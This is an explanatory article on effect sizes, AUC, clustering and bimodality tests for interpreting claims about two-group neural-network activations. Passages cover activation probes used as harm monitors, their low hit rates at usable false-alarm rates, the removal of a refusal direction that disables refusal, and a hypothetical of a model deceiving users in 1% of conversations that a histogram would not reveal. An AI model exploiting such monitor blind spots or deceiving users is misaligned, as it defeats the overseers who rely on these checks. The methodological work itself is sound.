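# Measuring two-peaked and clustered activations in neural networks: Cohen's d, AUC, silhouette score and their pitfalls

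## What does it mean for a network's activations to form two groups?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what networks compute, often report that these activations fall into two groups, such as one for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, or one for true statements and another for false ones. They support this claim with a statistic, usually Cohen's d, AUC, a silhouette score or a test for two peaks in the histogram. Some go on to conclude that the network contains a switch, a gate or a threshold. That conclusion goes well beyond what the statistic shows, because these statistics measure different things and "two groups" has at least five meanings that are easy to mix up.

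### From a prompt to one number

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that run one after the other. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream for each token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. The layers also contain neurons, each of which produces a single number. An "activation" can be one neuron's number or a token's whole residual stream, as the network computes it for a given input.

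We can run 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, through such a model and record the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of each prompt. The last token is the usual choice because each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last can depend on the whole prompt. This gives 200 lists of 4,096 numbers. Each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, which we can't plot directly. A direction is a line through that space, and a point's projection is its position along the line, a single number.

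A common way to choose the line is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) did this with a model's successful and failed attempts at problems. As a small example, suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and the harmful prompts average (4, 1, 3) and the harmless ones (1, 1, −1). The difference is (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). A new prompt with activation (2, 5, 1) has the projection 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, while the harmful average projects to 4.8 and the harmless average to −0.2. The new prompt's large middle number doesn't affect its projection because the two groups have the same average there.

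The other common method is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a label from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, which amounts to a projection, and compares it with a cutoff. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which looked for signs that a model's activations register errors, used linear probes because a nonlinear classifier could reach high accuracy with complicated boundaries that match no direction in the residual stream. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out two limits of probes. Researchers have to supply the labels, so a probe finds only what they were already looking for. A successful probe also shows only a correlation, so the network may not use the information.

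The two routes can disagree. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, compared 200 social media posts about self-harm with 200 control posts in four small models. Gemma-3-4B had the most accurate probe (AUC 0.82) but the smallest gap along the difference of averages (d = 0.71). They attribute this to Gemma's self-harm signal being spread over many dimensions, which a probe can combine better than a single difference of averages can. The size of a gap therefore depends on the direction along which it is measured, and a claim such as "the model separates self-harm posts" is incomplete without that direction.

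Most directions in activation space don't separate two groups of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models represent that they are in a test, compared 100 test prompts with 100 ordinary conversations. Trained directions reached an AUC of 0.7 or more, while random directions through the same activations stayed near 0.5, which is chance. Separation also depends on the layer. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), projections on a harm direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, stay near zero for about the first eight layers of a Llama model. Projections of harmful prompts then climb to 0.4 or more by the last layers, while those of harmless prompts stay near zero. The same prompts could therefore form one group at layer 5 and two at layer 30.

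### What rests on the separation

These measurements matter in practice for safety work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for cyberattack requests in the activations of Google's Gemini models. When a probe's score passes a threshold, the system can apply a mitigation instead of answering as usual. Google has deployed such probes. Any threshold makes mistakes where the two groups overlap, so one of the paper's designs uses two thresholds and passes the uncertain cases between them to a language model. For a monitor like this, the two groups must overlap little on the traffic it will meet, but the activations don't have to form two peaks, let alone act as a switch.

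Claims about what a model has inside it need more evidence. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) took the difference between two group averages and found that removing this one direction from the activations largely disabled refusal of harmful requests, while adding it made models refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that they differ, so "the refusal direction" now seems too simple a description. Research on knowledge also relies on separating groups. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) trained truthfulness probes on ten datasets and used AUC to check how well a probe carries over to another dataset. Researchers studying deception hope to read from activations what the output conceals. *Verbalizable Representations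 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, found directions for words like "secretly" and "trick" active in the intermediate layers of a model trained to write malicious code.

### Five things "two groups" can mean

In the weakest sense, the 200 projections form two groups if their prompts carry two labels. Somebody labeled 100 of the prompts harmful, but that doesn't guarantee any difference in the activations. If the labels came from a coin toss, the two groups would have the same distribution apart from chance. Even meaningful labels may not correspond to a difference in the activations. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, gives the example of an attitude survey. Male and female are real categories, but men's and women's answers may not differ noticeably, let alone form separate clusters.

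A stronger meaning is that the numbers come from two components, the distributions that a mixture model adds together, which are typically bell-shaped normal curves. For example, harmful prompts might follow one curve and harmless prompts another. The histogram may still have a single peak. Two normal curves of equal size and width, with centres one standard deviation apart, add up to one hump, and Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, plots a sum of three normal curves that also has only one. The components an analyst finds also depend on the shape they assume. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a biology paper about animal ornaments, warns that two or more normal curves will generally fit a single skewed population better than one curve does, which makes one type of animal look like two.

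Activations are two-peaked when the combined histogram of all the data has two peaks, or modes, with a dip between them. Labels cannot create these peaks. Suppose the 200 projections are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the harmful prompts are exactly those above 0.5. The histogram is flat, but the AUC is a perfect 1. The group averages are 0.5 apart and each group has a standard deviation of about 0.144, so d is about 3.5, which is very large. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) likewise observes that linear probes can divide data with the help of labels even where the density is uniform.

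"Cluster" is the most confusing of these terms because it has at least three meanings. *Bounds on the Number of Modes of a Gaussian Mixture Density* (2026) contrasts two traditions, one that equates clusters with mixture components and one that groups points whose uphill paths on the density lead to the same peak. *Mixture model modal clustering* (2016) shows how the two disagree whenever two components are too close together to form separate peaks. Methods such as k-means, and the silhouette score often used with them, rely on distances instead, so a cluster is a set of points that the method groups because they are near one another.

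Activations can have two peaks along one direction without forming distance-based clusters in the full space. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages lie 4 units apart along the harm direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so that the histogram has two clear peaks. Suppose also that along another direction, unrelated to harm, the activations follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 40. The k-means method minimizes the squared distances of points from their cluster's average. Splitting by harm reduces the squared distance by 4 per prompt, while splitting along the unrelated direction reduces it by about 1,000, so k-means splits along the unrelated direction. Real residual streams are somewhat like this. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) notes that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate their total spread, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language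 Models* (2024) reviews work in which such outliers grow with model size.

The strongest claim about two groups of activations is that they come from a discrete mechanism, which settles into one of two states and treats all inputs within a state alike. Clusters alone do not establish this, because they can also come from a gap in the inputs. If you read a thermometer 100 times in a freezer and 100 times in an oven, the readings form two tight, well-separated clusters, even though a thermometer responds gradually to temperature. In the same way, 100 blatantly harmful prompts and 100 bland ones can produce two clusters in a network that responds gradually to harm, because the test included no prompts in between. A perfect score at a single neuron does not show that the neuron is a switch, either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists several neurons with an AUC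 of 1.000 for Arabic, but reports no single neuron that controls the output language by itself.

A real switch can also stay hidden. If only 2 of the 200 prompts activate it, the histogram shows one peak and two outlying values. Averaging hides switches too, because the average of many all-or-none events changes smoothly as the events become more frequent. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) cites a similar warning from the modellers behind a theory that information enters awareness all at once. They caution that gradual reports may be a product of averaging across trials.

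### What the histogram counts

So far, each entry in the histogram has been a prompt, measured along a fixed direction. Papers also show histograms in which each entry is a neuron, and the two kinds can look identical.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two of them: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. For each neuron, they computed a score for how much each task contributed to its variation. In networks whose neurons use the softplus function, the histogram of this score had two peaks, and 74% of neurons were specialised for one task. In networks that use tanh, it had one broad hump, and 30% were specialised. Yet the tanh networks also contained sets of directions, each a combination of neurons,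 whose removal damaged one task and largely spared the other, so the single hump does not show that these networks fully mix the two tasks. On an index of this selective damage, the tanh networks scored 0.47 when the researchers removed these directions and 0.00 when they removed individual neurons.

One peak over neurons therefore did not rule out separate machinery for the two tasks. Two peaks would not have shown a switch either, because the histogram reduces each neuron to a single summary over all inputs, which discards how its activation changes from one input to the next. A neuron that works for only one task may still respond smoothly across inputs. The same caution applies to *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), which scores each neuron by how heavy the tails of its activation are. It finds two populations of neurons that diverge as models grow, which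 is a result about the division of labour among neurons.

A claim that a neuron acts as a switch has to be tested on its activations across many inputs. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, did this with 500,000 tokens of text in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. One neuron in layer 11 fired for 94.7% of tokens when seven other neurons were all silent, and for 0.5% when all seven fired. Balogh calls this arrangement a binary routing switch. But "fired" here means an activation above 0.1, and a cutoff turns any quantity into yes or no. When Balogh raised the cutoff from 0.01 to 1.0, the seven neurons' average firing rate fell from 79.2% to 23.4%, so more than half of their activations lie between those two cutoffs. If the activations had two well-separated peaks, moving the cutoff between them would hardly change the rate. Balogh does not claim that the neurons are ideal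 gates, and says that the size of the activation also carries information.

Neuroscientists can also repeat the same input. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes how a stimulus exactly at the threshold of awareness can produce a two-peaked distribution of brain responses across trials, and proposes looking for the same pattern in language models. Because the input is constant, the peaks cannot come from a gap in the choice of inputs, as they do in the thermometer example. But a language model computes essentially the same activations each time it processes the same text, so the experimenter has to introduce the variation, for instance by using text that the model sampled at random.

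### Which measure fits which question

The measures differ most usefully in what they need besides the numbers themselves.

| Measure | What else it needs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | Labels | How far apart are the two group averages, in units of the spread within a group? |
| AUC | Labels | How often does a random harmful prompt score above a random harmless one? |
| Dip statistic | Nothing | How far is the distribution from the closest one with a single peak? |
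| Bimodality coefficient | Nothing | Do the skewness and kurtosis of the distribution hint at two peaks? |
| Silhouette score | A partition, from labels or from a clustering method | How much closer do points lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other one? |

Shuffling the labels of the 200 prompts shows which measures depend on the labels. Cohen's d drops to nearly 0 and AUC to about 0.5. The dip statistic, which *Z-Dip* (2025) defines from the observed numbers alone, does not change. A silhouette score drops sharply if the partition came from the labels but stays the same if it came from k-means. If a paper doesn't report where its partition came from, readers can't tell whether the silhouette score measures how well the labeled groups separate or how well the clusters found by k-means do.

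The dip test can also mislead, because it may detect two peaks that have nothing to do with harm, such as one for prompts that end in a question mark and one for prompts that end in a full stop. Claiming that harmful and harmless prompts form two peaks therefore requires evidence that the peaks exist and separate evidence that they match the labels.

Researchers sometimes confuse a difference between group averages with a two-peaked distribution. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros report values of d from 0.71 to 1.26 for their 400 posts, call all of them large effects, and describe the histograms as showing "a clear bimodal distribution with overlapping tails". These values show that the averages differ, but two normal groups of equal size and width form a single peak at every d in that range. Any second peak in the histograms must therefore come from groups that are not normal or not equally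 wide, or from random variation in the bar heights.

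## How do Cohen's d and AUC measure the gap between two labelled groups?

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The division removes the numerical scale, which varies so much between networks that the raw difference is hard to interpret by itself. In a self-harm study of four models and two collections of posts, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found a raw gap of 3.1 for a small Llama model on one collection and 6,767 for Gemma-3-4B on the other.

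The two groups rarely have exactly the same standard deviation, so the formula pools them. Poldrack (2020) gives the usual version, which weights each group's variance by its size minus one:

s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Suppose 100 harmful prompts average 4.8 along a harm direction with a standard deviation of 3, and 100 harmless prompts average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 2. The pooled variance is (99 × 9 + 99 × 4)/198 = 6.5, so the pooled standard deviation is 2.55 and d is 5/2.55 = 1.96. With 180 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, the same averages and standard deviations give a d of 1.71, because the harmful group, which has the larger spread, now has more weight in the pooled variance. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros average the two variances without weights, which gives the same result when the groups are the same size, as theirs are.

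The standard deviation in Cohen's d has to come from within the groups. The standard deviation of all 200 projections together is about 3.57 because it is inflated by the gap between the groups, and dividing the difference in means by it gives only 1.40. For two groups of equal size, that ratio stays below 2 however far apart the groups are.

Since d is a ratio, it rises when the averages move apart and also when the groups get narrower. The statistics textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* gives an example from research on children who judge which of two numbers is larger. The effect in milliseconds shrinks from grade to grade, but the variability shrinks faster, so the standardized effect grows. Similarly, d can rise from layer 10 to layer 20 of a network even if the averages don't move apart, and readers can't check whether they did if a paper reports only d.

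### Counting pairs

AUC compares pairs of prompts rather than group averages. It is the fraction of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher projection, with ties counted as half. If three harmful prompts have projections 5, 3 and 1, and three harmless ones have projections 2, 0 and −1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 1 against 2), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher, and an AUC of 1 means that every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one.

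AUC stands for "area under the curve". To draw the curve, we flag every prompt that scores above a cutoff and lower the cutoff from the top of the scale to the bottom. As the cutoff moves, we plot the share of harmful prompts flagged (the hit rate) against the share of harmless prompts flagged (the false-alarm rate). The area under this curve equals the share of harmful-harmless pairs in the right order. It is therefore also the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%.

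For two normal groups with the same standard deviation σ, d determines AUC. Pick a random harmful projection and subtract a random harmless one. The result has an average of dσ, the gap between the groups. Its standard deviation is √2 × σ, because the variances of two independent numbers add. The harmful prompt scores higher whenever the result is above zero, and zero lies d/√2 standard deviations below the average. Hence

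AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The formula also holds for normal groups of unequal width, provided that d uses the unweighted average of the two variances.

| d | AUC | Best accuracy with one cutoff | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 54% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 66% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% | 37% |
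| 3 | 0.98 | 93% | 75% |

The last three columns assume that both groups are normally distributed with equal width, and the accuracy column also assumes that they are the same size. The best cutoff is then halfway between the averages, which gives an accuracy of Φ(d/2). *Effect Sizes* illustrates a d of 2 with the heights of young Dutch men and women, who differ by about 13 centimetres on average. A random man is taller than a random woman about 92% of the time, but the two distributions overlap considerably. The next section covers whether groups this far apart form two peaks, which requires a separate calculation.

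### Small, medium and large

Many papers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed these values to help researchers plan experiments. Researchers have to guess the size of an effect before they can choose a sample size, and Cohen gave them conventional guesses. In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) explains that he intended a medium effect to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer, a small effect to be noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large effect to be as far above medium as small is below it. He says he set the values subjectively. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs 64 cases per group if the difference is medium and 393 if it is small.

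*Effect Sizes* advises against labelling values of d "small", "medium" or "large" because the reasoning is circular. An effect is called small because d is 0.2, and 0.2 is called small. These labels suit activations even less than they suit psychology. In an experiment on people, much of the spread within a group comes from differences among the participants, but in a study of activations the researcher largely sets the spread by writing or selecting the prompts. A hundred harmful prompts built from one template may produce similar activations and a very large d, while a hundred varied ones may give a modest d with the same gap between averages. The researcher also often picks the direction and the layer, and picking them for their large gap inflates d further.

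In the self-harm study, Cohen's d depended strongly on the choice of texts. Across the four models, d ranged from 1.18 to 2.08 on posts from SH-Detection and from 0.71 to 1.26 on posts from X-Sensitive. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the difference to X-Sensitive's more figurative language and SH-Detection's cleaner labels.

Typical values also differ between the fields. *Effect Sizes* reports a median effect of 0.43 in a large survey of psychological research and treats a d near 2 as a reason for suspicion. Its example is a well-known study in which judges granted far fewer paroles shortly before a meal break, an effect of about 2. Later researchers found that the order of the cases was not random. For activations, a d of 2 is unremarkable, and a Llama model with only one billion parameters reached 2.06 on SH-Detection.

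A value of d is better judged by what it would let somebody do. Gemma's d of 0.71 on X-Sensitive is below Cohen's threshold of 0.8 for a large effect. If both groups are normally distributed, it corresponds to an AUC of 0.69, and a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 5% of the self-harm posts.

### What a change of scale does to peaks

AUC depends only on the order of the projections. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measured AUC along a refusal direction in models that take speech as input, and notes that offsets and scales don't affect it for this reason. Any transformation that preserves the order leaves AUC unchanged, including ones that create or destroy peaks.

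AUC doesn't show whether a histogram has peaks. The earlier flat histogram of 200 projections from 0 to 1 had an AUC of 1 and a d of about 3.5. Passing each projection x through the steep S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))) puts about 35% of the results below 0.05 and another 35% above 0.95, so the histogram has a tall peak at each end. AUC is still 1, but d doubles to about 7. Replacing each value with its rank makes the histogram flat again, and AUC remains 1.

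This can mislead people in practice because many probes apply an S-shaped curve as their last step. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, uses such a curve to convert its weighted sum to a probability. If the sums follow a single normal curve centred on the cutoff, with a standard deviation greater than √2 (about 1.41), the probabilities have two peaks. A histogram of probe outputs piled up near 0 and 1 may therefore come from activations with one broad hump. Plotting the weighted sums instead of the probabilities avoids this problem.

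Both measures also miss differences in which neither group tends to score higher. For example, a direction might track the sentiment of film reviews, with neutral reviews around 0 and opinionated reviews split equally between +3 (enthusiastic) and −3 (scathing), with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each point. Both groups average 0, so d is 0. An opinionated review scores above a neutral one half the time, so AUC is 0.5. Yet the groups barely overlap, and cutoffs at −1.5 and +1.5 would sort about 99.8% of the reviews correctly. Computing AUC on each review's distance from 0 would bring it close to 1. A d of 0 or an AUC of 0.5 therefore rules out a shift along the direction, but the groups may still be distributed differently along it.

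### Why a good AUC can make a poor monitor

The operator of a monitor has to choose one cutoff, usually one that gives few false alarms, because most traffic is harmless. Suppose d is 2 and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. The cutoff is then 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average and 0.33 above the harmful average. Only 37% of harmful prompts exceed it, even though the AUC is 0.92. If 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, the monitor catches about 370 of them and raises nearly 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are real.

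The 37% assumes that both groups are equally wide. If the harmless group has a standard deviation of 1 and the harmful group has a standard deviation of 3, with the harmful group's average moved to keep AUC at 0.92, the hit rate at 1% false alarms rises to 76%, because many harmful prompts score very high. If the harmful group has a standard deviation of 0.5 at the same AUC, the hit rate falls to 7%. Cohen's d, calculated with the unweighted average of the two variances, is 2 in all of these cases. An operator therefore can't use AUC or d to decide which monitor to deploy, so a paper that proposes a monitor should report the hit rate at the false-alarm rate it would run at.

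In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested across 15 models whether activations reveal harmful prompts better than the model's own refusals do. A refusal is a yes-or-no decision, so it has only one false-alarm rate. Any monitor can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall, so for their main comparison they set each monitor's cutoff to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of the harmful prompts, compared with 32% for refusals. Much of that gain came from replies that hedged or refused in unusual words, which automatic string matching had counted as answers.

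The same study used AUC to test whether a monitor's score tracks harm or refusal. A well-trained model tends to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so a score that tracks either property separates the two groups. Mishra and colleagues therefore also computed AUC between the harmful prompts a model refused and those it answered, comparing only prompts that the same number of other models refused. A value above 0.5 means that the score tracks this model's refusals even when harm is held fixed. AUC measures how well a score separates two labelled groups, so a high value doesn't show that the score tracks the property the labels name.

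### A significant difference can be useless for single cases

Papers sometimes support a claim of two groups with a tiny p-value, but a p-value depends on the sample size as well as the gap between the groups. The usual test statistic for two groups of n cases each is t = d × √(n/2), so for a fixed d it grows with the square root of the sample size. A larger sample only makes the estimate of d more precise. *Effect Sizes* cites an experiment in which Facebook hid some of the emotional posts that users would have seen and then counted emotional words in what those users wrote. With about 310,000 users, one comparison gave t = −5.63 and a p-value below 0.001, but a d of just 0.02, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.506.

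*Score Distributions, Not Cells* (Marrakchi, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026) calls two groups distinguishable if a statistical test on samples from each can detect that their distributions differ. It calls them separable if you can reliably tell which group a single case came from. More data makes groups easier to distinguish but not more separable, because the overlap between their distributions doesn't change. For example, if two normally distributed groups have d = 0.2 and there are 1,000 cases in each, the average p-value is close to zero, but the best possible classifier is right only 54% of the time.

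Marrakchi and colleagues encountered the problem in biology, while studying how drugs can change a cell's gene activity. They compared 379 drugs and an untreated control. At the higher dose, tests found a difference between nearly all of the roughly 72,000 pairs of treatments, with fewer than 20 exceptions. But classifiers trained to identify the treatment from a single cell were right only 24 to 31% of the time at that dose, and a large transformer did little better than a linear model. Averaging the same classifiers' outputs over all test cells from a treatment identified it correctly at least 99% of the time.

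Interpretability research is prone to the same confusion because tokens are so easy to collect. With 250,000 tokens per group, a d of 0.01 gives t = 3.5 and a p-value below 0.001. That calculation also treats tokens from the same document as independent, which they aren't. Averaging has the same effect as in the biological data. If d is 0.2 for single prompts, averaging over sets of 100 independent prompts shrinks the standard deviation tenfold and raises d to 2. A plot of these averages may show two clearly separate groups even though a single prompt's activation is almost useless for predicting its label. A claim about how the network treats each prompt has to be based on the spread of single prompts.

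### When d and a probe disagree

The self-harm study reports both Cohen's d along the difference between the group averages and the AUC of a linear probe. To compare them, we can use the conversion formula to turn each d into the AUC we would expect if both groups were normally distributed.

| Model | X-Sensitive: d | Implied AUC | Probe AUC | SH-Detection: d | Implied AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
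| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 2.03 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1.26 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.06 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 2.08 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

All values come from the layer where each model's probe did best. The two routes agree fairly well for most of the table, but Gemma is the clear exception on both collections.

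Cohen's d and the probe's AUC also peak at different layers. In Llama 3.2-3B on SH-Detection, d peaks at 2.20 in layer 14, halfway through the network, while the probe's AUC keeps rising until layer 27. A researcher using d would place self-harm information in the middle of the network, while one using the probe would place it near the end. The fall in d from 2.20 to 2.08 is about as large as the standard error of one such estimate with 300 posts per group. It is therefore safer to conclude that d stopped rising than that it declined, but the probe's AUC still kept rising after layer 14.

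The two measures can disagree because they use different directions. The difference of averages points where the averages differ most in raw units, however noisy the activations are in that direction. A probe can give noisy directions less weight. Suppose the averages differ by 2 along one direction with a standard deviation of 4, and by 1 along another, independent direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference of averages is (2, 1), which points mostly along the noisy direction, and d along it is 5/√(4 × 16 + 1 × 0.25) = 0.62. The best linear combination divides each difference by its variance, which puts nearly all the weight on the less noisy direction and gives a separation of √(2²/4² + 1²/0.5²) = 2.06. The corresponding AUCs are 0.67 and 0.93.

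A probe's AUC can therefore keep rising through the later layers as they add weak but reliable differences along many directions, while the line between the averages becomes noisier. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that directions in the middle layers may be strong but not yet sufficient for accurate classification. That seems doubtful for layer 14, because a d of 2.20 implies an AUC of about 0.94 and a probe can use the same direction.

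The example also weakens their explanation that Gemma's self-harm signal is spread over many dimensions. The same low d and high AUC would appear if the useful signal were concentrated in one direction and another, noisy direction skewed the difference of averages. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before taking the averages would be a quick first check.

On X-Sensitive, Qwen's probe AUC is instead lower than the AUC implied by d. With unlimited data, the best linear probe couldn't score below the implied AUC. But the researchers tested the probe on posts it hadn't seen, and they don't describe doing the same for d, which is higher when the same posts are used to choose the direction and to compute d.

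### Dividing by the spread in every direction

*The Concept Allocation Zone* tracks concepts such as credibility and negation through the layers of 35 models with a measure similar to Cohen's d. Its "separation" S is the distance between the two group averages in the full activation space, divided by the square root of the total within-group variance. This variance is summed over all dimensions (the trace of the covariance matrix) and averaged over the two groups. The denominator of Cohen's d includes only the variance along the line between the averages.

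If the activations vary equally in all D dimensions, the total variance is D times the variance along any one direction, so S = d/√D. With 1,600 dimensions, the width of GPT-2-XL's residual stream, a d of 4 becomes an S of 0.1. A reader who interpreted this S on Cohen's scale would conclude that the groups overlap almost completely, when a single cutoff could sort about 98% of the cases correctly.

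Real activations don't vary equally, so no fixed conversion exists. The previous section's k-means example, with a gap of 4 and an unrelated standard deviation of 40, also gives an S of 0.1, with only two dimensions. If the unrelated spread halved at the next layer, S would double even though the groups separated no better. The paper warns that S may not track linear separability, but uses it because the more exact measure, which includes the full covariance, is numerically unstable with so many dimensions. It finds that S often has several peaks when plotted across layers, which are different from peaks in a histogram of activations. Such a peak can mean that the groups moved apart or that unrelated variation shrank for a few layers.

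In the paper's GPT-2-XL example, the highest value among seven concepts is 1.17, for credibility at layer 45 of 48. If the activations varied equally in all 1,600 dimensions, this would correspond to a d of 47, which is implausible. The only firm conclusion is that d along the line between the averages is at least 1.17, because the variance along that line can't exceed the total variance.

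## How large must the gap be before the combined distribution has two peaks?

Two normal groups of equal size and width form two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so d must exceed 2. A d of 2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. At a d of 0.8, which many papers call large, the combined distribution has a single peak and is only about 8% wider than either group alone.

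*Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof and traces the result back to 1904. A normal curve bends downward, like the top of a hill, within one standard deviation of its average, and bends upward farther out. The midpoint between the two averages is d/2 standard deviations from each, and by symmetry the combined curve is level there. If d is below 2, both curves bend downward at the midpoint, so it is a peak. It is the only peak, because the sum of two normal curves has at most two peaks, and a symmetric curve with a peak in the middle has an odd number of them. If d is above 2, both curves bend upward at the midpoint, so it is the bottom of a dip with a peak on either side.

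When d is just above 2, the dip between the peaks is too shallow to see. In the self-harm study by Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, three of the four models had a d between 2.03 and 2.08 on SH-Detection. If both groups of posts are normal and equally wide, the dip at 2.08 is less than half a percent of the peaks' height, which is too small for a histogram of 600 posts to show. Under the same assumptions, the dip reaches 13% at a d of 2.5 and 36% at a d of 3.

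### Rare groups need a larger gap

When one group is smaller than the other, its peak can disappear into the side of the larger one. To find the condition, we measure projections in standard deviations from the midpoint, so that the averages lie at −δ and δ, with δ = d/2. The smaller group, on the right, has a share p of the data. With φ for the standard normal curve, the combined curve is

f(x) = (1 − p)φ(x + δ) + pφ(x − δ).

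Every peak and every dip is a point where the slope of f is zero. Setting the slope to zero, rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln((1 − p)/p) = 2δx + ln((δ − x)/(δ + x)).

The left side depends only on the shares. The right side is very large near x = −δ and very negative near x = δ. If δ is 1 or less, it falls all the way, so it equals the left side exactly once, and f has one peak. If δ is above 1, the right side falls, rises between −√(δ² − 1) and √(δ² − 1), and then falls again. It can now equal the left side three times, at a peak, a dip and another peak. This happens only if the left side is lower than the top of the rise, at x = √(δ² − 1). Two peaks therefore require

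ln((1 − p)/p) < 2δ√(δ² − 1) − 2 ln(δ + √(δ² − 1)).

For equal shares the left side is 0, so any δ above 1 satisfies the condition. This is the rule that d must exceed 2. For d = 3, δ is 1.5 and the right side is 3.354 − 1.925 = 1.429. The larger group can then be at most e^1.429 = 4.18 times the size of the smaller one, so the smaller group must make up at least 19% of the data. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) likewise reports that, for this gap, the distribution changes from one peak to two at a share of about 0.2.

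| d | AUC | Depth of the dip with equal shares | Smallest share that gives two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | No dip | None |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 13% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 36% | 19% |
| 3.5 | 0.993 | 57% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 73% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 91% | 0.02% |

Suppose a model deceives its user in 1% of conversations, and a direction separates deceptive conversations from honest ones with a d of 3. The AUC is 0.98, but a histogram of ordinary traffic has one peak, with the deceptive conversations in its right tail. A second peak would require a d of about 4.1, or about 4.7 if the model deceived its user in only 0.1% of conversations. If a researcher instead collects 100 deceptive and 100 honest conversations, the same direction gives two peaks, although d and AUC haven't changed. A single peak is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a distinct internal signal for a rare behaviour.

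A second peak may exist in theory but be impossible to find in the data. With a d of 4 and a share of 2%, the condition for two peaks holds, but the dip is only 3% below the smaller peak. In a histogram of 10,000 prompts with bars a quarter of a standard deviation wide, we would expect about 20 prompts in both the bar at the dip and the bar at the smaller peak.

### Groups of different widths

Astronomers who study star clusters use a measure called Ashman's D for groups of unequal width:

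D = √2 |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations. *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters* (2010) requires D to exceed 2 for a clean separation and considers a split with a lower D "not meaningful". The name comes from Ashman, Bird and Zepf (1994), in *Detecting Bimodality in Astronomical Datasets*, who themselves cared more about components than peaks. With 500 data points, their method could usually detect two components 1.75 standard deviations apart, where the underlying distribution has only one peak.

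Ashman's D is the same as Cohen's d when d is computed with the unweighted average of the two variances. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses this formula for Cohen's d to compare how a language model routes two kinds of mixed-language text, and repeats a rule of thumb that calls 0.7 large. An astronomer would read a D of 0.7 as no meaningful split. These readings don't conflict, because Cohen's labels describe the size of the difference between averages, not whether the groups are separate. Also, d is computed on groups that a researcher labelled, while D is usually computed on components that a program fitted without labels.

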